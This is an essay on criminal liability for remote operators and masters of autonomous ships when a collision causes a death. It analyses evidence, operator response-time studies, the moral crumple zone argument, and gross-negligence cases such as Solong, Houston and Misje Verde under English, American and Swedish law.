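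The best-known decision comes from aviation. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in southern England and killed eleven people. Sussex Police asked the High Court for material that the air accident investigators held. In 2016 the court released film from cockpit cameras but refused to release statements the pilot had made to the investigators, or material from experiments and tests they had done after the crash.

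If a court took the same approach to a MASS, prosecutors would probably get the ship's logs and video but not the operator's interview. They might not get the investigators' simulator tests either. Those tests may be the best evidence of whether anyone could have intervened, and without them the police would have to commission their own.

United States law is looser. Federal statutes keep NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages, and the Coast Guard's casualty reports out of civil and most administrative proceedings. Neither statute mentions criminal trials, but the hearsay rules and the defendant's right to confront witnesses would still normally require prosecutors to call witnesses to prove the facts.

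### Questioning the people in the control room

Logs can show what was on the operator's screen, but usually only the operator can explain what they understood. Investigators should hear that account early and before anyone plays back the recordings, because a witness who has watched a replay can find it hard to separate what they noticed at the time from what they have just seen.

An operator under suspicion also has good reason to stay silent. IMO's mandatory code for casualty investigations requires investigators to tell seafarers what the investigation is for and let them take legal advice on the risk of incriminating themselves. But the code defines a seafarer as someone who works "on board a ship", so a remote operator may not have these protections unless national law extends them.

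The same uncertainty affects the newest guidance, which IMO's Legal Committee adopted in March 2025. These guidelines concern the fair treatment of seafarers whom foreign authorities detain over alleged crimes at sea. According to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025), they cover due process and protection from arbitrary detention, coercion and intimidation. Seafarers should also keep their wages, medical care and right to repatriation during the proceedings. The guidelines are also meant to improve coordination among the states involved, shipowners and seafarers.

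The protections for detained seafarers fit a master whom police take off a ship in a foreign port. A Norwegian operator arrested in a control room in Norway is not in a foreign jurisdiction and already has the ordinary rights of a suspect there. A Polish master arrested in the same room is abroad and might need help with wages and getting home, but may not count as a seafarer. A state could choose to treat such a person as a seafarer. That would also help the prosecution, since a court is more likely to admit a statement that investigators obtained fairly.

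### Building the timeline

Once the records are safe, investigators can work out how long anyone had to act. If two vessels are on a collision course and neither changes course or speed, the calculation is:

**time available = distance ÷ closing speed**

Closing speed is the rate at which the distance between two ships shrinks. It equals the sum of their speeds only when the ships meet head-on. Two ships that approach the same point at right angles, each at 12 knots and equally far from it, close at about 17 knots.

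Suppose a crewless container ship making 12 knots runs down a drifting fishing boat at 02:14. The closing speed is 12 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a minute.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:09:00 | 1.0 mile | The boat becomes detectable on the ship's camera |
| 02:11:30 | 0.5 miles | The software raises an alert at the operator's desk |
| 02:12:00 | 0.4 miles | An attentive operator would have understood the danger |
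| 02:12:30 | 0.3 miles | Last moment at which a hard turn would have missed the boat |
| 02:14:00 | 0 | Collision |

At the time of the alert, the ship was 150 seconds from the boat (0.5 ÷ 12 hours). The turn had to begin 90 seconds before impact, so the operator had 60 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and give the order. If understanding the alert took 30 seconds, 30 seconds remained for the other steps.

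The evidence for these times varies widely in quality. The logs should show when the alert and the collision occurred. To establish when the boat became detectable, investigators can study the raw video and send a similar boat out on a similar night. They can use the ship's manoeuvring trials or a good simulation to work out the last moment when a turn would have avoided the collision. The time at which an attentive operator would have understood the situation is a matter of opinion, because that operator is hypothetical, and lawyers will dispute it.

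Small changes to the facts can shift the blame. At 18 knots, with the same distances, the operator would have had only 40 seconds between the alert and the last chance to turn, so whoever chose that speed would have cut the available time by a third. If the software had raised the alert as soon as the boat was detectable, the operator would have had three and a half minutes. Investigators should therefore ask why the alert came later, and whether somebody had raised the threshold because of earlier false alerts.

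How long the operator had to intervene also depends on what their job was. If the company expected them to watch this ship's camera continuously, the time starts when the boat became visible on the screen, which could be well before 02:11:30. If the company had assigned them three ships and told them to wait for alerts, it starts with the alert. The task allocation summary should show which arrangement applied, but investigators should compare it with what operators actually did on ordinary nights.

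Other people may have had a chance to act. The master should have received the alert too, and an operator's response to an alert at one desk should be visible at the other relevant desks (II/13.3). A colleague who saw the operator silence an alert and carry on talking could perhaps have spoken up, but may not have had a legal duty to do so.

The timeline should continue after the impact, because a fisherman may survive the collision and drown half an hour later. If the ship sailed on and nobody ashore called the coastguard, failing to raise the alarm may have caused the death even if nobody could have prevented the collision. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson observed an exercise on an uncrewed river ferry in which professional rescuers, and people playing the passengers and the remote operator, dealt with a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection with the shore. They found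 problems with coordination, communication, awareness of the situation and physical access. Prosecutors should therefore be careful about assuming that a prompt call would have brought a prompt rescue.

### How sure a court must be

In an English homicide trial, the jury must be sure that proper conduct would have saved the victim. The Court of Appeal applied this requirement strictly in 2020, when it quashed Ceon Broughton's conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. His girlfriend had died at a music festival after taking a drug he had given her. An expert put her chance of survival with timely medical help at 90 per cent. The court held that a jury could not be sure from this evidence that she would have lived.

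Suppose prosecutors replay the fishing boat case in a simulator with twenty competent operators, and eighteen of them turn in time. The defence will cite Broughton and argue that the accused, like the other two, might have failed to turn in time even without the phone call. The prosecution can answer that the legal comparison is with a reasonably careful operator, and that eighteen out of twenty is a fair indication of what such an operator would have done. This defence is unattractive, but it is not obviously a bad one if the two who failed were also careful. No court has had to decide this question for a remote operator.

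The defendant's conduct does not have to be the only cause of the death. If the software raised its alert late but still left the operator a minute to respond, an operator who wasted that minute can be a legal cause of the death, and so can whoever was at fault for the late alert.

Tests of this kind also need to allow for the time it takes to realise that something is wrong. In 2009 an airliner hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. Pilots in a simulator, who knew what was about to happen, landed back at LaGuardia in some runs, provided they turned immediately. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the problem and choose what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed. A replay for a criminal court needs a similar delay, and its length can be justified only by measuring how long people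 take to respond.

### How quickly remote supervisors respond

The most useful experiment comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people in a simulator and varied five things:

- The participants were either navigators or video gamers.
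- They monitored passively for 5 minutes or for 30 minutes before anything went wrong.
- They supervised one vessel or three.
- They had 20 seconds or 60 seconds to deal with the critical event.
- They had a decision support system, or did without one.

Each participant intervened twice. In the first intervention, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take control without being prompted.

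People performed worse with three vessels, with the shorter time and without decision support. Thirty minutes of monitoring made them more bored than five minutes did, but affected their performance only slightly. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

Those results bear on the fishing boat case because the 60 seconds between the alert and the last useful turn match the longer of the two periods. If the operator had only one ship and good decision support, the conditions were like the easier ones in the experiment. An operator with three ships, no decision support and 20 seconds could argue much more convincingly that the task was unreasonable.

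But five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and the experiment had only 32 participants. It is therefore better at showing that a factor matters on average than at predicting how a navigator with three ships and 60 seconds would do. A preliminary version with the same title, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), described some of the results differently. In that version, the length of monitoring mattered in combination with time pressure, and skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in the gamers' favour. An expert witness who relied on the finding about boredom could expect questions about this difference.

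A supervisor who is away from the desk needs much longer. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 qualified masters about being called to the bridge of a conventional ship. The paper treats the situations as similar because, to a master in a cabin, the ship runs itself until the phone rings. The masters estimated that in an emergency they took 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, though some said it could take ten. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates.

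In the fishing boat case, a master who took 2.9 minutes to respond to the alert would have been ready 24 seconds after the collision. The provision that masters should receive alerts at all times is therefore of little use in a case like this, unless the alert comes several minutes earlier or the master is already at a desk.

Masters of conventional ships usually have enough time to take over. In the most stressful call to the bridge each could remember, they had an average of 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late, and needed 3.1. Of the 37 masters who judged how well that takeover had gone, 27 called the handover by the officer of the watch effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A remote supervisor may have only alarms to rely on. Wróbel and colleagues point out that the times are estimates from memory and that the masters had to walk to the bridge, unlike someone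 at a console. They cite other research suggesting that a person already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more.

### Several ships and failures without an alarm

There is little evidence on how many ships one person can watch. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, had 13 participants monitor one, three or six simulated vessels at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Each completed four scenarios, three of which included a planned incident. Those monitoring three or six vessels reported feeling less aware of the situation and having a heavier workload than those monitoring one.

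This is weak evidence for any particular limit, because each group had only about four people and the interface was a first version. The evidence for assigning six vessels to each operator is not much stronger. Arholm notes that MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, had suggested that number, with five minutes of active attention to each vessel and then half an hour of passive monitoring. The project did not explain how it arrived at six, and marked the results as inconclusive.

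Software that fails without raising an alert is a more serious problem, since the operator has to notice the failure unaided. Arholm describes a 2018 maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues with 12 participants. All but one of those without specific training missed a failure that triggered no alarm. Earlier research on automation had found that the more reliable a system is, the less likely people are to notice when it fails. So a company can improve its software and have fewer accidents, yet have operators who are worse at catching the failures that remain.

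Prosecutors should distinguish from the start between an operator's failure to respond to a clear alert and a failure to notice that the software had missed a boat and given no alert. The first is strong evidence against the operator, while the second is much weaker because most people in that position might have done the same.

Better screens should help, though it is hard to say how much. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, a study from April 2026, tests "contrastive" explanations of why the system chose one manoeuvre rather than another. Participants watched two encounters with a single vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined what the system proposed. The researchers reminded them that time was short but did not assess how quickly they reacted. The study can therefore help a designer choose what to display, but a court cannot use it to determine whether an explanation would have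 sped up or slowed down a supervisor's response.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose an interface that monitors the operator's state and adjusts how much it explains. If companies adopt this interface, investigators will need to secure its data on the operator's state too, because the data could show that the system detected that the operator was overloaded but did not reassign the work.

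### What simulators leave out

People in a simulator know that something is going to happen and are there for only an hour or two, whereas a remote operator may go months without having to intervene. In a classic 1950 experiment, which Arholm also describes, participants watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds, and their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour. The longer monitoring period at NTNU lasted thirty minutes, ending roughly where that drop began, so the study's finding on boredom is weak evidence about the seventh hour of a night shift.

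Skills also fade in real service. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, based on interviews with navigators and designers, describes rapid skill loss among the crew of the automated ferry Korsvika. Practising manual control, even when the automation could easily have done the job, seemed to help. After a death, investigators should find out when the operator last steered a ship by hand and whether the company had set aside time for such practice.

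Tests on real vessels are rare and small. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a live trial in a sheltered harbour basin in Trondheim, where five internally selected participants took over a research vessel and described their thinking aloud. The trial examined awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. Such a trial can reveal confusing controls, but it cannot establish how long a surprised operator needs, because there were only five participants and they knew they were about to take over.

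Most of these limits make simulated supervisors look better than real ones. If careful people fail a task in a simulator, the accused probably had little chance in the real event, but their success is weaker evidence that the accused should have succeeded at four in the morning. However, participants usually have little practice with the system, and an experienced operator may be quicker. A replay using the company's own operators, on their usual equipment and late in a shift, would partly correct for these differences. Placing the critical event in a long, dull session, without telling the operators when it will come, would also help.

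### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and a confused crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Public accounts focused largely on pilot error, and much less on how automation had shaped the pilots' situation.

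When a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) causes a death, blame seems very likely to fall on the people who are easiest to identify. There is always a human master, and control room video may show the operator, but the engineer who set the alert threshold two years earlier is much harder to find.

The usual reply is that people who accept a supervising role accept its duties. Masters have always answered for things they did not personally do, and they receive authority and pay in return. If automating a task removed the supervisor's responsibility, an owner could buy software and leave nobody accountable for a whole fleet. The operator also chose to make a private phone call.

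The experiments support Elish when an operator is blamed only for not paying closer attention. In a flight task that Arholm describes, researchers had trained participants not to trust an automated aid completely. The participants still relied on it too much, and when it failed they did worse overall than people who had no aid. In another study, pilots were more prone to this over-reliance than students. If warnings and experience don't reliably prevent the problem, it is unfair to treat every lapse as a personal failing, even when the operator agreed to stay alert, because a person may be unable to do so for eight hours with nothing to do.

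They do not support the view that supervisors are helpless. A person at a desk with one ship, a clear alert and a minute to act can reasonably intervene. If an operator hears the alert and continues a phone call, the limits of human attention do not explain the failure. In that case the reply to Elish seems right, and the presence of software does not excuse the operator.

Accepting a role also matters less if the person could not refuse its conditions. A master has overriding authority and can slow a ship down or refuse to take on a third ship. A junior operator whose manager adds a third ship halfway through a shift has much less choice. If a master knew that three ships were too many and carried on, the important decision came at the start of the shift, so the timeline should start there. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the outcome would have been different with fewer ships.

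In the best-known road case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. The safety driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. American investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

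The case against the driver was sound on causation. Elish's argument is more persuasive about who else might have been held responsible for the death, since Uber knew its drivers' task was dull and had stopped putting a second person in the car.

Shipping companies could produce much better evidence than either side had in Tempe. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should help to test a system in realistic conditions before it is certified (II/9.12.2), and should take part in drills afterwards. If a company ran some drills without notice, at all hours and with operators supervising their usual number of ships, it would soon know how long they take to respond. After a death, those figures could show that the accused was far slower than colleagues doing the same job, or that hardly anyone there could have acted in time and the company had known this for months.

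## Deciding whether the fault was serious enough to be a crime

Suppose a court finds from the logs that a remote operator had a minute to turn the ship and spent it on a private phone call. The operator owed a duty to the people in the ship's path, neglected it and caused a death. The court must still decide whether the neglect was bad enough to be a crime, and the threshold differs between countries.

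| Country | Main offence | Fault required | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Gross negligence manslaughter | Truly exceptionally bad negligence, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Life |
| United States | Seaman's manslaughter | Ordinary negligence, on the usual reading | Ten years |
| Sweden | Causing another's death | Negligence, though a minor case brings only a fine | Two years, or six for a gross case |

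Like Sweden, other countries with codified criminal law punish negligently causing a death. The maximum sentence is six years in prison in Norway and five in Germany. A Norwegian court could therefore convict an operator whom an English jury would acquit on the same evidence.

American courts do not entirely agree on how negligent a defendant must be to be guilty of seaman's manslaughter. The Fifth Circuit held in 2005 that ordinary negligence is enough. But in 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed the charge against the captain of the dive boat Conception, on which 34 people had died in a fire, because the indictment did not allege gross negligence. Prosecutors charged him again, this time alleging gross negligence, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

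### The English test

The leading English case, Adomako, concerned an anaesthetist who was supervising a machine. During an eye operation in 1987, the tube carrying oxygen from a ventilator to the patient came loose. John Adomako noticed nothing until an alarm sounded more than four minutes later. He then checked other equipment and gave a drug, but did not check the tube, and the patient died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction in 1994.

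Later judges refined the test. In Broughton, the 2020 festival case, the Court of Appeal drew on several years of decisions to identify six elements, as Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* explains:

1. The defendant owed the victim an existing duty of care.
2. The defendant breached that duty through negligence.
3. When the breach happened, the risk of death was both serious and obvious.
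4. It was reasonably foreseeable at that time that the breach gave rise to such a risk.
5. The breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it.
6. The circumstances of the breach were truly exceptionally bad, and so reprehensible that they required criminal punishment.

The negligence in the second element is essentially ordinary civil negligence. Dingemans (2026) confirmed this in *Hongchi Xiao v R*, an appeal over the death of a diabetic woman at an alternative healing workshop. The judgment also treats the waiver she had signed as having no effect on criminal liability for negligence, so a company running a crewless ferry could not protect its operators from that liability by making passengers accept a disclaimer.

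The third element requires a risk of death, not just of serious injury. This could matter for small craft, because a four-metre survey boat drifting into a yacht at two knots may not create an obvious risk of death. A cargo ship running at a rowing boat plainly does.

Juries decide the sixth element, and judges have to warn them how high the threshold is. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, collects the main rulings in its guidance *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*. Even very serious mistakes "are nowhere near enough". A conviction is more likely if the defendant committed a series of serious breaches, ignored colleagues' warnings or deliberately overrode a system designed to be safe. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew of the risk, but a jury may judge a reckless defendant more harshly.

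The law holds a trainee operator to the standard of a competent one, so poor training and inexperience do not excuse a breach of duty (the second element). A jury may still consider them when deciding whether the breach was serious enough to be a crime (the sixth element), along with working conditions such as the number of ships on the operator's screens.

### Rose and the check that nobody made

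Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test. According to At Work Partnership's *Legal News*, a colleague had taken images of his retinas that clearly showed a problem, but Rose seems to have looked at different images by mistake, perhaps another patient's. The boy died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017.

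If Rose had looked at the right images, she would have seen that the boy was in danger. But the court held that a jury must consider what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen with the knowledge Rose had when she breached her duty, excluding what a proper examination would have added. 2 Hare Court (2017) notes that the boy had shown no symptoms such as headaches or nausea. The court did not accept that the mere possibility of the check revealing something life-threatening was an obvious risk of death. It feared that professionals would otherwise become guilty of manslaughter for omitting routine tests that nearly always find nothing.

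Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads Rose as subtly changing the Adomako test to require that the risk was obvious to the defendant, not just that it should have been. The result can seem perverse, because an optometrist who looks at the image and does nothing is easier to convict than one who never looks.

Still, Rose does not protect everyone who fails to look. Adomako did not know the tube was loose either, but any anaesthetist knows that a patient on a ventilator may die if nobody watches the oxygen supply. According to CPS guidance, an omission can also amount to manslaughter if there were other clear warnings at the time.

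### The Solong

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong, sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber estuary at 16 knots. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision caused an explosion and fire, and killed Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman who was at Solong's bow.

Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. Prosecutors showed that the tanker had been visible on Solong's systems for more than 30 minutes and to the naked eye for 12, according to the CPS's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026). The voyage data recorder showed no change of course or speed before the impact. A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026.

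Three days later the trial judge, Andrew Baker, issued two documents, both called *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026). One contains his sentencing remarks and the other his ruling on the facts. He needed the ruling because the jury's verdict did not settle what had happened on the bridge. Motin had told the jury that he kept a proper lookout and then made mistakes:

| Time before impact | Distance | Motin's account |
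|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 miles | He identified the risk of collision. |
| 12 minutes | 3 miles | He was watching the tanker by eye and decided to turn at about 1 mile. |
| 4 minutes | 1 mile | He tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, but failed. |
| Just under 2 minutes | 0.5 miles | He believed he had no steering and carried on at full speed. |

Baker found this account highly implausible. Motin said that stickers on the steering buttons had confused him, but another master had explained them to him almost a year earlier and he had sailed with them for months. Had his account been true, he would have ordered a crash stop (putting the engine into emergency reverse) with half a mile left. For a minute after the collision he did nothing except pull back the throttle, which suggests that the impact surprised him. He also described the collision to his chief engineer as if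 he had noticed the tanker only at the last moment.

The judge therefore thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 ship's time, nearly 47 minutes before the impact. The ship's radar picked up the tanker ten minutes into that period. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of it. Motin probably did not know the tanker was there until he hit it, or just before.

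This finding reduced the sentence. A master who saw the tanker, kept going at full speed and did not warn his crew would have shown a blatant disregard for a very high risk of death, which the sentencing guideline treats as high culpability. Baker placed the failure to look at the very top of the medium category, which has a range of three to seven years. He took off one year for mitigation, including Motin's previous good character and some late remorse, and imposed six years. Motin must serve four of them before he is eligible for release.

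The judge gave Motin less credit for good character because Motin routinely sailed with the bridge navigational watch alarm off, which counted as evidence of complacency. The alarm sounds if the officer on watch does not regularly show signs of being alert, and Motin knew that SOLAS required it. The judge did not find that the disabled alarm was a cause of Pernia's death, because he called it speculative to suggest that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

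### An operator who never looks at the screen

Motin's case differs from Rose's because the risk of death was obvious from what he knew before he stopped looking, even though he did not see the danger shown on the radar screen. Baker did not discuss Rose, but he explained why the risk was obvious. Motin was approaching an anchorage that he knew from earlier voyages, and crew on either ship could have been working near the point of impact. He did not need to see the tanker to know that taking a ship through that area at 16 knots without a lookout could kill someone.

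An operator steering a ship remotely through a busy harbour is in much the same position. An operator who turns away from the screens for ten minutes knows that nobody is looking where the ship is going.

An operator is harder to convict if software is keeping the lookout. Suppose a ship has to avoid ten boats on each crossing and the software misses one boat in a thousand. If the operator looks away for a whole crossing, the chance that the ship will head for a boat without anyone noticing is about 1 per cent. The prosecution could argue that nobody would board a ferry with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal collision. The defence could reply that the operator had supervised fifty crossings without a problem and had no reason to think this one would be different.

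Under Broughton, a serious risk is one that is much more than minimal or remote, but no court has set a percentage. If the software improved to one miss in 100,000 boats, the chance would fall to about 0.01 per cent, and the defence would probably win. So the better the software, the more inattentive an operator can be without being convicted under the English test. This is tolerable if fewer people die, but little would then deter an operator from ignoring a reliable ship altogether.

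An operator who hears an alert and carries on talking has had a clear warning, so Rose offers the defence little help. A silent message on a screen that the operator is not watching is more like the retinal image in Rose. With a silent message, prosecutors would do better to rely on what the operator knew before looking away, for example that alerts at that desk made no sound. Their case would be stronger still if the operator had muted the sound and so knew that a warning might go unnoticed.

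### Miami and Houston

Under the usual reading of the American statute, prosecutors need to prove only that the accused belongs to a group the statute covers, was negligent in duties on the vessel and thereby caused a death. They do not have to meet the demanding third, fourth and sixth elements of the English test. Two recent cases show how much easier the American test is to meet.

On 28 July 2025 Yusiel Lopez Insua was pushing a 60-foot construction barge across Biscayne Bay in Miami with a 25-foot tug, the Wood Chuck. A crane and a deckhouse on the barge blocked his view ahead, and he had not posted a lookout there. A small catamaran from a youth sailing camp lost its wind and stalled in the barge's path. The barge ran over it and three girls drowned. Electronic evidence showed internet activity on Insua's phone during the trip, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tug Captain Pleads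 Guilty to Seaman's Manslaughter for Miami Collision* (2026). He pleaded guilty to seaman's manslaughter in July 2026.

An English prosecutor might well have won this case too. Insua knew that he could not see ahead and that nobody else was looking, and he was crossing a bay used by small boats. As with Motin, the risk was obvious without knowing about the particular boat.

The Houston case is closer to the hypothetical operator on the phone. The NTSB found that a 39-minute personal call left the pilot of the Yangze 7 unaware of the towing vessel Miss Peggy ahead. The call ended two minutes and 16 seconds before the collision. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted the pilot, Darris Jefferson, for seaman's manslaughter over the death of Aquarius Lowman, a 25-year-old deckhand. *Houston Ship Pilot Faces Historic Manslaughter Charge After Fatal Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that federal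 officials describe the prosecution as the first of its kind against a ship pilot. Jefferson is presumed innocent, and his first court appearance was scheduled for 24 November. If convicted, he could face prison and a $250,000 fine.

The defence could argue that Jefferson was off the phone for the last two minutes before the collision. Prosecutors may then have to show either that he could still have prevented it in that time or that the call had already made him miss his chance. The defence could also argue that other people failed to keep a proper lookout. The ship's bridge team did not detect the Miss Peggy until it was less than a ship's length ahead, and the towing vessel's captain did not notice the bulk carrier coming up from astern. Their failures would not excuse Jefferson if his own negligence was also a legal cause of the death.

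The Houston Pilots, the local pilots' organisation, had no policy against personal calls at the time. That gives the pilot only limited protection, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, as an American appeals court held in a 1932 civil case about tugs that had no working radios to receive storm warnings. The American Pilots' Association has also said that the pilot's performance fell below professional standards. But a jury that had to find gross negligence might give more weight to the lack of a policy.

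The NTSB has since recommended that the Coast Guard prohibit anyone directing a vessel's movements from using phones and similar devices for personal purposes. It counted at least ten marine casualties between 2009 and 2024 in which distraction by such devices was a probable cause or contributing factor. If the Coast Guard adopted a ban worded broadly enough to cover control rooms, a remote operator's private call would become much stronger evidence of negligence.

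### The Misje Verde

The Swedish case is the most relevant to divided supervision because two qualified people were on the bridge and each thought the other was keeping the lookout. On the evening of 28 July 2026, the Norwegian cargo ship Misje Verde, almost 90 metres long, was heading south through an archipelago north of Gothenburg at about 12 knots. Two leisure boats ahead of it were going the same way at about 7 knots. The ship ran down one of them, a cabin boat called Doris with a family of four aboard. The mother and daughter drowned, and the father and son survived with severe hypothermia.

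*Pilot and master both convicted*, an English summary of the judgment, describes how the pilot offered to take over the steering and the master accepted. A few minutes later the master asked whether he could do some paperwork, and the pilot did not object. The master spent most of the voyage at a desk on the bridge and did not look at the radar again after leaving port. The pilot steered, planned the route, made radio reports and called himself a taxi. In court, the master said both of them had been keeping the lookout, but the pilot said the master had.

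The prosecutor had about 15 minutes of saved radar images. At a closing speed of 5 knots, the ship would have been about 1.25 miles behind Doris at the start of the recording. Both leisure boats appeared on the radar the pilot was using and on a second one that nobody was watching. About six minutes before the collision, when the ship was about half a mile away, the pilot adjusted the filter that removes echoes from rain and waves. The boats became harder to see and then disappeared from that screen. The recorder saved an image only every 15 seconds, so the court could not know exactly what the pilot had seen, but it concluded that the boats must have been visible several times on both radars.

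Swedish prosecutors charged the ship's master and pilot with causing death, causing bodily injury and negligence in maritime traffic. The maritime offence covers anyone who fails to show good seamanship to prevent an accident, unless the negligence is minor. The prosecutor called it unusual to charge a pilot, but said this one had taken a very active role in the navigation and had accepted that the master was busy with other things (Schuler, 2026, *Swedish Prosecutors Charge Ship Master and Pilot Over Fatal Collision*).

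On 30 September the Gothenburg District Court convicted both men on all counts. Each had taken some steps to keep a lookout, but neither had kept the constant and careful watch that the collision rules require, according to *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter olyckan på Tjörn* (Eriksson, 2026). The master had overall responsibility for the failure to settle who was watching. The pilot was also responsible because he had taken on more of the ship's navigation than a pilot's job requires. The court did not regard the negligence as minor, given how important a lookout is among islands in summer.

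Prosecutors had asked for prison, but the court gave both men conditional sentences, which involve no prison time unless the offender breaks the conditions. It also fined the pilot. The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident* reports that the pilots' association complained about the precedent. In Eriksson's *Styr man fartyget måste man ha koll* (2026), the retired pilot Martin Staf called the verdict reasonable but said that pilots do sometimes steer while officers do other work.

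The judgment is not final. The appeal court will wait for the official accident investigation before taking up the case, Cedar News reported in late November (*Hovrätten väntar med att ta upp båtolyckan vid Tjörn*, 2026).

An English jury might have acquitted both men. Each did some of what he should have done and relied on another experienced professional for the rest, which is much less serious than Motin's 47 minutes without a proper lookout. Swedish courts can convict for this sort of fault partly because the sentences can be so light.

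According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen på Misje Verde*, the master told the court that he was responsible for everything aboard but could not stand watch 24 hours a day. A remote master could make the same argument for relying on software, and it might be stronger. Nobody had clearly assigned the lookout on the Misje Verde, whereas the approved documents should assign it on a ship that follows the MASS Code. If those documents assigned the lookout to the software, and the operator did everything they assigned to a person, the Swedish reasoning would be much weaker against the operator. If they only listed the lookout as shared between the operator and the software, a court could treat the two much as the Swedish court treated the master and the pilot.

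### Failings that carry over to a control room

All four cases involve a poor lookout, but they differ in what distracted the defendants or kept them from noticing. Most of these failings could also happen ashore.

| What went wrong | Case | Equivalent in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use | Miami, Houston | The same conduct at a different desk |
| Watch alarm off | Solong | Muting alerts, or disabling a system that checks whether the operator is awake |
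| Cargo blocking the view | Miami, Misje Verde | Sailing with a broken or dirty camera |
| Radar filter hiding small boats | Misje Verde | Raising the threshold at which the software reports a boat |
| Nobody sure who was watching | Misje Verde | Two operators, or an operator and software, each covering only part of the job |

Phone use is the kind of fault that applies most directly to remote operators, because a private call distracts a person from the work wherever they are sitting and is easy to end. An operator who muted alerts would also struggle to persuade a jury that this was an ordinary lapse, unless nearly all of the alerts were false and the company knew it.

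The threshold and the camera are harder cases. On the Misje Verde, the same person adjusted the radar filter and watched the screen, but in a control room, an engineer may have set the threshold for a whole fleet months earlier. The Misje Verde was carrying an excavator, and the company had forbidden sailing with it aboard if the ship was lower in the water at the stern, as it was that evening. The court accepted that neither man knew of this instruction. A remote operator may likewise not know that a camera has a blind spot, and under Rose it would be hard to call a risk obvious if the operator had no reason to suspect it.

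Motin's failure to keep a continuous personal lookout is only partly comparable to the same failure by a remote operator supervising several ships. Motin was the only person looking ahead on a ship that depended on him, whereas a company that gives one operator three ships has itself made a continuous personal lookout on each impossible.

People on a bridge can do some things that an operator ashore cannot closely match. Motin could have saved Pernia by sounding the general alarm, but the operator of a crewless ship has no crew to warn and could only sound the whistle or call the other vessel by radio. People aboard can also step outside to look and listen, and may feel a collision, though neither man on the Misje Verde noticed that the ship had hit anything, according to Fogde (2026), in *Tjörnkaptenen släpps ur häktet i väntan på dom*. Without a sensor that detects impacts, the operator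 of a crewless ship is even less likely to notice hitting a small boat, so prosecutors should be slow to treat a failure to stop as callousness.

Control room operators can also make mistakes that none of these defendants could have made. They might send the right command to the wrong ship, or dismiss a true alert because the previous forty were false. Judges will have to decide, without a body of earlier decisions to guide them, how a competent operator deals with such problems.

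### Whether ordinary negligence should be enough

There is a good case for punishing supervisors of automated ships for ordinary negligence. People in small boats cannot protect themselves from a ship that does not detect them, and the care that would save them often takes little effort. A master aboard also has a personal reason to avoid a collision, which could kill the master too. An operator fifty kilometres away does not share that danger, so the threat of punishment may be more necessary to encourage care.

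The gross negligence test also becomes harder to satisfy as software improves, because any single lapse by the supervisor is less likely to kill. Yet in the rare cases when the software fails, the victim depends entirely on the supervisor. English law already accepts a lower standard on the roads, where causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison. It would be odd if a remote operator who carelessly killed a rower could escape a homicide charge that a careless van driver would face.

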